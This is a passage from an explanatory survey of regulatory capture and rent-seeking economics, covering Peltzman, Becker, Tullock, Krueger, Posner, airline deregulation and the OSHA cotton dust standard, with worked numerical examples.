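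Suppose, for example, that consumers buy q = 100 − p units at price p and production costs nothing, so profit is p(100 − p). Let political support equal profit minus (L/2)p², where L measures how strongly consumers punish the politician for high prices. A small price increase changes support by 100 − 2p − Lp per unit of price. Support is highest where this equals zero, which gives p = 100/(2 + L).

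| Consumer opposition (L) | Price | Quantity | Profit | Consumer surplus | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 1,875 | 2,812.5 | 312.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 90 | 900 | 4,050 | 50 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Deadweight loss is value that nobody receives, because some people who would have bought at a lower price buy nothing. With free entry and no costs, the price would fall to zero and consumers would get the whole 5,000.

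If consumers don't oppose the industry, the politician picks the price a monopolist would choose. Any opposition lowers the price, because the last increase up to the monopoly price adds so little profit. Cutting the price from 50 to 49 lowers profit by only 1 but raises consumer surplus by 50.5. The industry still always gets something. Even when L is 8, raising the price from 0 to 1 adds 99 to profit and reduces support by only 4.

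Peltzman concluded that a regulator will rarely serve one economic interest exclusively. An industry can therefore have great influence and still face rules it dislikes. He expected regulation to favor producers more in depressions and consumers more in expansions. He also expected politicians to gain most from regulating industries that were either highly competitive or close to monopoly, since they gain little by changing a price that already lies between the competitive and monopoly levels.

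The model deals with prices, but the reasoning should extend to safety. An official who relaxes inspections a little may save firms a lot of money with little public reaction. Relaxing them further saves less and risks more anger, so the official would usually stop before inspections disappear. The result would look like weak, corrosive capture. But this depends on people noticing the danger, and they notice a price increase much sooner than a missing inspection.

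### Becker and the cost of waste

In 1983 Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, analyzed what happens when groups compete by putting pressure on government. Deadweight loss is central to his account, as Baily explains it. Taking a dollar from one group delivers less than a dollar to another, and the gap widens as the transfer grows.

In the same example, raising the price from 0 to 10 costs consumers 950 and gives producers 900, so consumers lose about $1.06 for each dollar that producers gain. Raising it from 25 to 50 costs consumers 1,562.5 and gives producers 625, or $2.50 for each dollar. As the price rises, consumers have more reason to resist further increases and producers have less to gain from them. Becker concluded that this limits how inefficient regulation can become.

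Regulation should therefore be more common where it corrects a market failure, because a rule that creates value has more gains to share and causes fewer losses that would provoke opposition. This brings the theory much closer to public-interest theory. Finding that safety rules exist mostly where there are real hazards would fit both. The theories still differ on the terms of those rules, which Becker would expect well-organized producers to influence.

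His limit may not be tight. In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, Susan Dudley writes that deregulating trucking, railroads, airlines and telecommunications produced efficiency gains equivalent to 7 to 9 percent of GDP. If that is roughly right, the political system allowed a great deal of waste for decades.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Airlines were the theory's best example and later a difficult test of it. According to Borenstein and Rose, the federal government began controlling airline fares and market entry in 1938. Stigler wrote that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) had not allowed a single new trunk line (a major long-distance carrier) to start up since the board was created.

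Existing airlines also needed permission to fly new routes. Common Dreams' *Airline Deregulation* (2013), an article hostile to deregulation, reports that the CAB approved fewer than 10 percent of applications for new routes between 1965 and 1978. Continental waited eight years for permission to fly between San Diego and Denver. The CAB had no authority over flights within a single state, and Dudley writes that interstate flights cost much more per passenger mile than these did.

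Since the airlines could not compete on fares, they spent some of this extra money on adding flights, many of them half empty. According to Baily, the average share of seats filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s. Airlines and their employees gained about 10 percent of revenue from regulation until the late 1960s, after which the gain shrank.

Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on airline regulation, with the law professor Stephen Breyer on his staff, and President Carter supported reform. The Airline Deregulation Act, which became law on October 24, 1978, ended federal control of fares and routes but left safety regulation in place. Public-interest theory can easily explain that division, because competition could hold down fares but passengers still couldn't check for themselves whether a plane was safe.

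Stigler's theory did not predict that an industry would lose its protection. The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argued in 1985 that neither capture theory nor economic events explained deregulation well. They gave more weight to economists' criticism of regulation and to the officials who acted on it. *What caused airline deregulation* quotes them as writing that they "would not have bothered" with their study if economic events were the main explanation.

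Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, replied that the theory does predict deregulation, but only once producers gain too little from regulation to defend it. He reviewed several industries to see whether this had happened.

| Industry | What happened before the change | Peltzman's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Gains disappeared by the early 1970s amid bankruptcies | Fits |
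| Airlines | Competition in service used up the companies' gains | Fits |
| Stock brokerage | Brokers spent their gains competing for large clients, some of whom traded elsewhere | Fits |
| Banking | Limits on interest rates drove depositors away | Fits |
| Oil | A sharp rise in world prices upset the balance between producers and consumers | Fits |
| Trucking | Union members still earned a premium of more than 30 percent, and it was growing | Does not fit |
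| Long-distance telephone | Microwave technology made competition possible | Fits public-interest theory better |

Peltzman's critics disputed his facts as well as his reasoning. Baily reports that Roger Noll and Michael Levine, the paper's discussants, argued that the gains from regulation in airlines and telecommunications were rising before deregulation. They also pointed out that railroads had been losing money for years before Congress acted, which makes the timing of deregulation hard to explain. Peltzman thought that airline unions might still have been benefiting in 1978, but he treated the companies' losses as decisive. But in trucking he counted the workers' gains against the theory, so a fair test would have to settle in advance whose gains matter.

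Peltzman later described a case that neither account fully explains. In 1971 he worked on a plan to deregulate railroads and trucking as a staff member of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, told the group to drop it because most members of Congress had truckers and a Teamsters local in their districts. As president, Ford told one of his economic advisers to make the same reform the top priority. By then inflation was high, and falling prices in a major industry had become politically valuable, which in Peltzman's model means that L had risen. But economists had already worked out the reform Ford chose, and high inflation alone would not have given him a reason to choose it over more price controls.

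### The laws industry fought

Stigler's theory explained social regulation, which covers health, safety and the environment, less well than economic regulation, such as control of fares and entry. Within two years of his article, Congress had created new federal programs for air pollution, workplace safety and consumer products. Industry fought them, and Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist, later judged that capture theory did not anticipate such laws.

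Under Stigler's theory, these laws should have failed, because their benefits went to millions of people who breathe air or use products, while their costs fell on companies with money, expertise and trade associations. Stigler did allow for rules that hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but he called them exceptional and said the same theory could explain them.

One defense is that large companies gained from the laws because they could bear the costs more easily than small ones. Carpenter accepts in ProMarket (2021) that environmental rules probably gave larger firms some advantage, but notes that those firms spent heavily to oppose them. He adds that the companies that stood to benefit most from the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought them "tooth and nail." A company can misjudge its interests, or later profit from a law it opposed, but it did not acquire a law that it spent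 money trying to stop.

Another defense drops the focus on industry. In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, the legal scholar Richard Epstein argues that organized groups still drive regulation but that industry often loses to them. He gives civil rights groups as an example, and says that websites have made organizing much easier. This version fits the events better, but it weakens Olson's premise, since large groups with scattered members can now organize too. The theory also no longer predicts that producers will win.

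Peltzman concedes that the theory does not explain well why regulatory programs begin or end, but thinks it explains why industry has so much influence over them in between. For safety regulation, this is the most useful part of Stigler's argument. It gives an economic reason for the decline Bernstein described, but it is much narrower than Stigler's 1971 claim.

### Reading purpose from effect

When Stigler reprinted the article in 1975, he added a rule for inferring a law's purpose. Announced goals can be misleading, he argued, so "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." His suspicion of announced goals is reasonable. But Carpenter and Moss require proof of industry intent for a finding of capture, and Stigler's rule would let a researcher prove intent simply by showing that industry gained.

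Carpenter considers this a logical error. In a model he published in 2004, a neutral regulator has to judge products whose safety is uncertain. The regulator has more data on older companies, so it can be more confident about them. Over many decisions, older companies get quicker or easier treatment, even though nobody designed the system to favor them.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator estimates the chance that a company's next product is safe by adding one success and one failure to the company's record, a standard correction for small samples. An incumbent with 18 safe products out of 20 gets 19/22, or 86 percent. An entrant with no record gets 1/2, or 50 percent. If the regulator requires an extra trial when the estimate is below 80 percent, only the entrant has to pay for one, so the incumbent gains an advantage without lobbying for it. Carpenter adds that in later work he and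 his colleagues found his model fits the Food and Drug Administration's behavior far better than Stigler's theory does.

A policy can also begin by mistake and then gain defenders. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in Lancieri and colleagues' collection, cites research showing that fires in the United States fell by 43 percent between 1987 and 2017 while the number of firefighters rose by 54 percent. In Britain both fell. American fire crews now also rush to medical emergencies, which Shleifer says saves few lives, if any. Under Stigler's rule, a researcher would conclude that firefighters' unions designed the policy. Shleifer believes that officials who misunderstood the evidence started it, and that the unions now make it impossible to end.

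Noll warned that someone nearly always gains from a regulation, which opens the theory to a charge of circularity. A researcher looks for the winners, infers that the law was meant for them, and then counts the law as evidence that powerful groups get the laws they want. Since nearly every law has winners, almost no law could count against the theory. Peltzman's version has the same weakness if researchers infer L from the price the politician chose, because they would then take a high price as proof that consumers were weak and a low price as proof that they were strong.

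Stigler said his theory would be contradicted if a group with more to gain and lower costs of political action lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. To test this, a researcher has to measure each group's stakes and organizing costs without looking at who won. Stigler followed this sounder method in his truck study, where he measured the length of rail hauls independently of the weight limits he was trying to explain. The laws of the 1970s look like the kind of result that would contradict him, at least if trade associations found it cheaper to organize than the public did.

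## Rent-seeking and the cost of competing for privilege

Stigler's theory concerns who wins a privilege from the government. Other economists asked how much people spend trying to win one, and whether that spending is also a loss to society.

### Rents, profits and capture

A rent is income above the minimum needed to keep a firm or person in an activity. If a taxi driver would do the job for $40,000 a year, and a limit on taxi licenses raises the driver's income to $55,000, the extra $15,000 is a rent. Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain or keep a rent rather than to produce something.

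Ordinary profit-seeking can also lead to high income. A company that designs a cheaper truck recorder may earn more than it needs to stay in business until rivals copy the design, but truckers get a cheaper recorder. If the company instead persuades officials to require a useless feature that only it sells, truckers pay more for no benefit. Rent-seeking is harder to tell apart from ordinary profit-seeking when the required feature makes trucks a little safer.

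Rent-seeking is about what firms spend, while capture is about what happens to policy. A firm can waste money on years of lobbying without capturing anyone. An industry can also capture an agency while spending very little, for instance if officials give in to avoid a fight.

### The cost economists left out

In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger published an estimate that monopoly had cost the American economy only about 0.1 percent of gross national product in the 1920s, according to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*. Harberger counted just the deadweight loss. Economists treated the monopolist's extra revenue as a transfer from customers to owners, which left society no poorer overall.

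In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), the economist Gordon Tullock argued that monopoly, like theft, leads people to waste resources on gaining or preventing it. A stolen radio still works, but thieves spend time and money on stealing, and owners spend money on locks. Firms likewise spend money to win protection from the government, and consumers may spend money to stop them.

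The cost of competing for monopolies could also explain why monopolists' recorded profits looked so small. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), Tullock imagines a firm that can gain a monopoly worth $100 by investing $99. Proper accounts would show a profit of only $1, even though customers pay the full monopoly price.

The cost can be large. In the earlier example, with demand of 100 − p and no production costs, a monopoly price of 50 created a deadweight loss of 1,250 and a profit of 2,500. If firms use up resources worth the whole 2,500 competing for the monopoly, society loses 3,750 in total.

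Three leading journals rejected the article. Tullock recalls that two considered it wrong and that the third replied, in a letter signed by Stigler, that the article's ideas were already well known.

### Import licenses in India and Turkey

The term "rent-seeking" comes from *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974). Anne Krueger studied countries that limited imports by requiring a license. A license holder could buy goods at the world price and sell them at home for much more.

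The way officials handed out import licenses determined how firms competed for them. In India, firms could get licenses for imported materials in proportion to their factories' capacity, so a firm might gain by expanding a plant that was already partly idle. Where officials decided case by case, firms traveled or moved to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. Even bribes could cause waste, Krueger argued, because people would spend years in school to compete for the jobs that attracted them.

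Krueger estimated that rents in India in 1964 totaled 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income. Import licenses accounted for about 10.3 billion. For Turkey in 1968, she had prices for a sample covering about 10 percent of imports. These goods cost 1,443 million lira, including duties and landing charges, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 percent markup, she valued the import licenses for these goods at 1,404 million lira. Extending that estimate to all imports put the value of licenses at about 15 percent of GNP.

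Krueger measured the value of the privileges and inferred that people must have competed hard for them because they were worth so much. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) notes that many articles treat her estimate as the amount of rent-seeking, when it is only an upper bound, though the post mistakenly attributes the Indian figure to Turkey. Using a wider range of controls than Krueger, Mohammad and Whalley's *Rent Seeking in India* (1984) estimated the cost at 30 to 45 percent of GNP for 1980–81. It also assumed that people spend as much on seeking rents as the rents are worth.

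### Do rivals spend the whole prize?

*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974; journal version 1975) makes the best-known argument that competition for a monopoly uses up the whole rent, which economists call full dissipation. Posner assumed that anyone can compete for a monopoly and that the inputs used in competing do not become more expensive as people buy more of them. Firms then keep spending until the expected profit from seeking a monopoly is zero.

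Suppose ten firms have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $1 million. Each will spend up to $100,000 to get it. If they all spend that much, the winner makes $900,000 and seems to have got a bargain, but the ten firms together have spent $1 million. Posner thought these costs had mostly escaped notice because the losers bear most of them, in failed lobbying campaigns and unsuccessful applications.

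Posner applied the idea to Harberger's figures. With a 6 percent monopoly markup and Harberger's assumption about demand, the transfer from customers is about 33 times the deadweight loss. The total cost therefore rises from 0.1 percent of GNP to about 3.4 percent. Posner did not trust this number, because Harberger had inferred monopoly prices from recorded profits, and the cost of winning the monopoly would already have reduced those profits.

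The argument is also a reason to auction privileges rather than award them through hearings. When the government held hearings to award television licenses, applicants spent money arguing their cases. Posner noted that an auction would turn much of that expense into a payment to the public.

Economists usually study this competition with a model that also goes back to Tullock, in which spending works like buying lottery tickets. If a firm spends x and its rivals spend R in total, it wins a prize V with probability x/(x + R). Its expected gain is Vx/(x + R) − x. The firm stops spending when another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when VR/(x + R)² = 1. With n identical firms, R is (n − 1)x, so each firm spends (n − 1)V/n².

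| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

The prize in the table is 100. Two rivals together spend half of that and ten spend 90 percent, so Posner's result needs many competitors. It also depends on how spending affects the outcome. If the highest spender always won, even two equal rivals would on average spend the full 100 between them.

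Changing the other assumptions can reduce spending a great deal. Suppose an incumbent would gain 100 from a license and an entrant only 25, because the entrant would have to cut prices to find customers. The incumbent then spends 16 and the entrant 4, and the incumbent wins 80 percent of the time. Free riding lowers spending further. If two industries, each with ten equal firms, compete for a prize worth 100, and the winners share it equally, each firm considers only its own tenth, so the two industries together spend 5.

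### Paying to avoid a bad rule

Firms seek favors from politicians. Fred McChesney, a law professor and economist, argued that politicians also threaten firms with harmful laws so that the firms will pay them to drop the threat. He calls this rent extraction.

*"Pay to Play" Politics Examined* (McChesney, 2002) gives the example of a proposed $1 tax on a six-pack of beer. To add hypothetical numbers, suppose brewers sell 10 million six-packs at $10 each, and that each $1 increase in price makes people buy 1 million fewer and brewers supply 1 million more. The tax would reduce sales to 9.5 million and leave brewers with $9.50 per six-pack. They would lose about $4.9 million, so they would pay politicians' campaigns anything up to that amount to stop the tax, whose revenue would have gone to the Treasury.

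The brewers get no favor from the state. They are protecting income earned in a competitive market as a return on their investment in breweries. According to an Independent Institute review of McChesney's book, he expects threats to be the more attractive strategy when supply responds little to price. A company that has already built an expensive plant cannot easily leave.

Rent extraction makes corrosive capture harder to identify. When a legislator proposes a strict safety rule and drops it after the industry donates, the industry appears to have bought weaker regulation, even if the legislator never wanted the rule or the rule was a bad one. To identify capture, an investigator would need to know whether the rule would have served the public and whether its sponsor was working to pass it before the money arrived. A successful threat leaves no law to study, which may be why economists overlooked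 rent extraction for so long.

### So little money

In 1972, Tullock noticed that political spending was much smaller than one would expect if privileges were worth billions and rivals spent most of that value competing for them. American campaigns were then spending about $200 million, while government spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions.

The gap between political contributions and the value of the policies that donors cared about was still there 30 years later, when *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) compared the two for 2000.

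| Donors | Contributions | Policy | Policy value per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement | about $10,000 |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | about $6,700 |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | about $770 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) | about $50 |

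The table overstates the puzzle because these sums are not all rents. The government gets weapons for its $134 billion, and farmers repay some of their loans. Sugar is a clearer example. The industry's contributions in 1985 totaled $192,000, and government auditors later estimated that consumers transferred $1.1 billion a year to sugar producers and processors. Under the contest formula, two equal rivals competing for a $5 billion prize would each spend $1.25 billion.

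Legal limits do not explain the gap. Companies give through political action committees (PACs), which collect money from employees and pass it on to candidates. Only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 limit, and 40 percent of the Fortune 500 had no PAC.

A study of trade policy also suggests that political contributions have little weight. In a model by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, a government cares about public welfare and contributions, and industries offer it money in return for protection from imports. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, fitted the model to American non-tariff trade barriers in 1983. They estimated that the government gave welfare a weight of about 0.98 and contributions a weight of about 0.02. In their 1997 working version, they had estimated that the weight on welfare was 50 to 88 times the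 weight on contributions.

A ratio of 0.98 to 0.02 means that a government would need at least $49 in contributions to accept a policy with a net cost to the country of $1. An industry would therefore have to contribute at least $49 million to get a barrier with a net cost of $1 million, far more than industries are known to give. Goldberg and Maggi inferred the weights from the pattern of protection and used contributions data only to decide which industries were politically organized. The model explains fairly well which industries got protection, but it does not show that contributions paid for it. Their measure of protection was also rough, since it recorded how much of an industry's trade the barriers covered and not how severe they were.

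### Cheap influence, weak influence or hidden spending

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that contributions buy little influence, and that most people give for much the same reasons they give to charity. About 21 million people gave in the 2000 election, and the average of $115 each was too small for donors to expect a favor in return. Even 94 top executives at 12 large companies gave only about $51 per $100,000 of their pay. In most of the earlier estimates the researchers reviewed, contributions had no significant effect on legislators' votes.

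Enthusiasm for a candidate explains small donors well, but it is less convincing for companies. In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) cite evidence that corporate executives and directors provide 19 percent of federal campaign donations. Their giving to a member of Congress rises by 11 percent when the member joins a committee that matters to their company. People who gave only out of enthusiasm would have no reason to give more because of a committee assignment.

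Bombardini and Trebbi argue that researchers have missed much of the spending on political influence. Lobbying alone came to more than $4 billion in 2023, and some people who advise companies on influencing policy never register as lobbyists. Companies also seek influence through charity. They count 14.3 percent of corporate foundations' grants as political, partly because the foundations favor the districts of useful legislators. "Social welfare" groups need not name their donors and may spend half their money on politics. Such a group can pass the other half to a second group, which spends half of that, and so on until nearly all the money has gone to politics.

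Bombardini and Trebbi added up the channels they could measure and estimated that the political effort of S&P 500 companies in 2015–16 came to about 0.05 percent of revenue. The average was $7 million per company, not far below the $9.9 million that the median chief executive earned. This is much more than PAC contributions alone, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 0.5 percent of revenue. Hidden political spending therefore probably explains part of the puzzle, but not most of it.

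A count of lobbying would leave out rent-seeking that isn't political spending, such as Krueger's idle factories and the half-empty flights that airlines ran when they could not compete on fares. Posner treated those flights as a cost of the regulated price, but not a complete waste, because passengers got better service.

The remaining explanation is that influence can be cheap. McChesney argues that a lobby need not pay each legislator what a policy is worth, because a market price reflects the value of the last unit sold, not the total value of everything sold. Ansolabehere and colleagues reply that such bargains should attract more buyers until the price rises. But a sugar quota is useful mainly to sugar producers, so few others have reason to bid for it, and each producer can leave the lobbying to the rest. A company can also gain influence without spending anything if it credibly threatens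 to fund a legislator's opponent and never has to carry out the threat. Bombardini and Trebbi write that Walmart gives little to the Arkansas delegation because so many of the state's voters depend on the company.

Lobbying can bring high returns even when it seldom works. LSE's summary of research by Karam Kang reports that lobbying was associated with a 0.05 percent greater chance of a desired policy becoming law, and that even this small change brought monetary returns. If the figure means percentage points, lobbying for a policy worth $1 billion has an expected value of $500,000. A firm that spent $250,000 would double its money on average, although nearly all such campaigns would make no difference. The firm might still have no reason to spend another $250,000 if doing so raised the chance by less.

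Estimates of the returns to political spending need careful interpretation. Bombardini and Trebbi report a study in which companies that had donated to narrow winners earned stock returns about 3 percent higher than companies that had backed narrow losers. For a company worth $10 billion, that difference is $300 million. A donation of a few thousand dollars probably did not produce this gain alone. It more likely reflects a wider relationship with the politician. *How Lobbying Matters* (2025), a review of recent research, finds that lobbyists also gain influence by giving officials information and mobilizing citizens. *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, another review, found only one study that separated the effect of lobbying from what would have happened anyway.

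Low spending on lobbying is poor evidence that an industry lacks influence. In *Delegation and Lobbying*, Groll and O'Halloran (2025) model an agency that proposes a rule and an industry that then lobbies to weaken it. Suppose the agency wants a strictness of 10, the industry wants 0, and the industry's lobbying cost is the square of its effort. If lobbying does not reduce the agency's well-being, the agency proposes 20 because it expects the industry to weaken the rule. The industry makes an effort of 10, and the final rule is 10, as the agency wanted. If each unit of lobbying reduces the agency's well-being by 8, the agency proposes 12, the industry makes an effort of 6, and the final rule is 6. If each unit reduces it by 20, the agency proposes no regulation, and the industry gets everything it wants without lobbying.

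## Safety rules that burden rivals more than their supporters

Firms seeking government privileges usually want a subsidy, a quota or a license. A firm can also gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs".

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive smaller ones out of business. Predatory pricing is expensive for the large firm, which loses money on more units than anyone else and can only hope to recover the losses later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market, because the rivals produce less and the price goes up. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

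They took another example from the economist Oliver Williamson, who had analyzed an antitrust case about an industry-wide wage contract. The contract was more expensive for small producers that relied on labor than for large ones that relied on machines.

### How a new cost can raise profit

A safety rule might require every textile mill, whatever its size, to install a ventilation system that costs $100,000 a year. For a large mill that makes 10 million yards of cloth a year, the system would add 1 cent to the cost of each yard. For a small mill that makes 500,000 yards, it would add 20 cents. If both mills kept making the same amount, their yearly profits would change as follows.

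| Rise in price per yard | Large mill | Small mill |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| 1 cent | 0 | −$95,000 |
| 5 cents | +$400,000 | −$75,000 |
| 20 cents | +$1,900,000 | 0 |

The large mill gains from any price rise above 1 cent, at its customers' expense. But a fixed cost does not change the cost of making one more yard, so a mill that stays open has no reason to make less cloth. The price rises only if some small mills close or new ones don't open. If foreign mills supply the missing cloth, the large mill may just lose its $100,000.

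Salop and Scheffman's formal model also covers costs that grow with output. In it, one large firm sets the price and many small firms follow. If a rule adds m to the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and the large firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

m / (1 + e/((1 − s)f))

Here s is the large firm's market share. If the price rises 1 percent, buyers cut their purchases by e percent and small firms increase their output by f percent. With s at 0.5, e at 1 and f at 2, the price rises by half of m. A rule that costs small mills 10 cents a yard then raises the price by 5 cents, and the large mill gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If buyers can easily switch to other cloth, so that e is 4, the price rises by only 2 cents.

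### Old plants, new plants and inspectors

A rule can also burden rivals more through a grandfather clause, which exempts existing plants or products. Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, point out that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held new plants to tighter standards than old ones. A reasonable argument for this is that adding equipment to an old plant often costs more than designing it into a new one. But a grandfather clause protects small incumbents, which a fixed cost would hurt, and burdens entrants of any size.

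Officials can also enforce a uniform rule unevenly. Bartel and Thomas found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspected small and non-union firms more intensively per worker in the mid-1970s. The imbalance against small firms had mostly disappeared by 1978, and it may not have been deliberate. If inspectors visit every plant once, a plant with 20 workers gets five times as many inspections per worker as a plant with 100.

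### The cotton dust standard

Textile workers who breathe cotton dust can develop a lung disease called byssinosis. On December 27, 1974, OSHA gave notice that it planned a standard limiting the dust, as Dyer recounted in *The Cotton Dust Standard* (1986). OSHA tightened the limits in 1978, and the new standard took effect in 1980.

The industry's trade association, the American Textile Manufacturers Institute, challenged the standard and lost in the Supreme Court in June 1981. The Court ruled that OSHA does not have to balance costs against benefits when it sets a standard. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the Court had left that question open in an earlier case about benzene.

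The lawsuit makes it hard to argue that the textile industry as a whole acquired the rule. Some companies might still have expected to gain from it, and economists looked for signs of this in share prices. An event study compares a share's actual return with the return expected from the market's movement. For example, if a company's shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market and the market rises 2 percent, the expected return is 3 percent. If the shares rise 5 percent, the extra 2 percentage points are an "abnormal return," which researchers attribute to news about the company or its industry.

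Two such studies reached opposite results. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, found gains, while Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, found a probable loss. Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, describe how the two studies' designs differed.

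| | Maloney and McCormick | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The standard taking effect in 1980 | 17 events in the standard's development |
| Data | Monthly returns of 14 textile firms over 12 months | Daily returns |
| Effect on cotton firms | Positive | Negative, about 23 percent of market value |
| Advantage for larger cotton firms | Yes | None found |

The evidence for a gain is weak. The returns were measured over twelve months, so they would also reflect anything else that happened to the 14 textile companies in that time. Makers of man-made fiber gained too, perhaps because investors expected buyers to switch away from cotton, or because something unrelated lifted textile shares that year. By 1980, investors had also known for more than five years that a standard was likely, so share prices should already have reflected much of its effect.

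Hughes and colleagues dealt with the last problem by following the standard through its development, but their result is also uncertain. None of the 17 events had a significant effect on its own. Their combined effect was consistent with anything from an insignificant loss to a loss as large as OSHA's original cost estimate, and the best single estimate was 23 percent. This is good evidence against a large gain but weaker evidence of a large loss.

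They also explained why the companies would not gain. According to Feroz and colleagues, they had indirect evidence that foreign producers would supply much more cloth if the price rose. American mills therefore could not raise prices enough to cover their costs, and a large mill gained little even if its small competitors suffered. Neither study could fully observe those competitors, because privately owned mills have no share price.

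### After the large mills complied

A company that fought a rule may want to keep it after paying to comply. Viscusi (1984) concluded that the cotton dust standard had improved workers' health as expected and had cost much less than forecast, but still far more than he estimated the results were worth. He also wrote that large firms now appeared to have a vested interest in the standard. In 1992 he added that large firms that had complied "no longer advocate changes in the regulation," presumably because the cost of complying kept newcomers out.

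His reasoning makes economic sense. A mill that has spent $10 million on equipment gets none of it back if OSHA repeals the standard, but a new competitor would save that amount. However, the evidence is thin. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia, public support, or the many obstacles to changing American policy. They require industry action for a finding of capture, and a company that stops asking for repeal has not clearly acted.

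The large mills may also have been content because their new machines were better. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Five Rules That Save Workers' Lives*, cites a 1983 study that put the actual capital cost at $245 million and annual costs at $83 million, both less than half the predicted amounts. The lower-dust machines were on average seven times faster than the old ones. A company with faster machines could be better off even if the standard kept no competitors out.

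Feroz and colleagues tried to measure these gains by comparing companies' revenue with their assets, equity and costs in each year from 1974 to 1991. They found that surviving companies became more efficient after 1980, especially the large ones. Over those years, the number of large textile companies in their data fell by 24 percent and the number of small ones by 43 percent.

This is consistent with the standard hurting small mills, but it does not isolate the standard's effect. Import competition was also driving companies out, and the study has no unregulated industry for comparison. In apparel, which the study also covers, the number of large companies fell by 48 percent and the number of small ones by 46 percent. The efficiency gain is also uncertain, because 1991 alone accounts for more than half of the surviving textile companies' average score after 1980.

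OSHA (2000) reported that, in a review of the standard begun in 1998, it had asked for alternatives that would reduce the impact on small businesses. An agency trying to protect large mills would have little reason to ask for these, although federal law requires agencies to consider small businesses when they review such rules.

### Uneven effects and predatory purpose

Bartel and Thomas looked for similar advantages across American manufacturing. They distinguished the direct effect of regulation, the cost of complying, from the indirect effect, the advantage a firm gets when its competitors' costs rise more. They wrote that an activity counts as predation only if it damages competitors, benefits the predator and harms consumers.

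They used data on manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978, with about 600 observations in each analysis. Data on the cost of OSHA rules were scarce, so they used the penalties OSHA imposed instead. For EPA rules, they used each industry's spending on operating pollution controls. They then tested whether the effects of regulation on wages and profits varied with an industry's average plant size, its level of unionization, and its share of employment in the Northeast and Midwest, which they called the Frostbelt.

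Regulation was associated with lower wages in industries of small, non-union plants in the South and West, and with higher wages in industries of large, unionized plants in the Frostbelt. Moving from no Frostbelt employment to the highest share in the data raised the estimated effect on wages by 5.4 percent, and moving from no unionization to the highest level raised the estimated effect on profits by 12.8 percent. Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionized Frostbelt firms were gaining wealth at the expense of small, non-union firms elsewhere.

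Their profit estimates do not support the part of this conclusion about size. With unionization and location held at their averages, regulation reduced profits at every plant size they reported, including the largest. They considered their profit data inferior and suggested giving more weight to wages. But both sets of data describe whole industries, so neither can show a large firm taking business from a small rival in the same industry.

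In 1985 Bartel and Thomas called regulation a predatory device that "can be utilized" to enrich some firms at others' expense. The journal version of their paper, published in 1987, made the stronger claim that regulation "indeed is utilized" in this way. Carpenter and Moss quote that passage as an example of a vast inference from a statistical correlation. Bartel and Thomas had anticipated the objection that the uneven effects were innocent by-products of safer workplaces and cleaner air. They rejected it, arguing that OSHA and EPA had made the effects more uneven than necessary and that Congress had shown no interest in reform despite growing evidence that the agencies were inefficient.

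These arguments do not establish a predatory purpose. Congress fails to reform many programs for many reasons. Bartel and Thomas also suggested that unionized firms were often safer than others before OSHA began regulating them. Any rule that brings dangerous plants up to the level of safe ones will cost the dangerous plants more, so an agency that cared only about workers would produce the same pattern. They also did not test whether the rules harmed consumers on balance, and in 1985 they acknowledged that their argument was "in a strict sense" incomplete.

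A more suggestive example is EPA's requirement that plants in areas with clean air meet tighter standards than plants in areas with dirty air. This is hard to explain as a way to protect health, since pollution does more harm where the air is already bad, but Congress may also have wanted to keep clean areas clean. The requirement protected factories in old industrial regions from competitors that might have built elsewhere.

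### How a neutral regulator can favor established firms

A neutral regulator can favor established firms simply because it has more data on them, as in the earlier example of an incumbent with 18 safe products out of 20. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) worked out how this affects the time a firm waits for approval.

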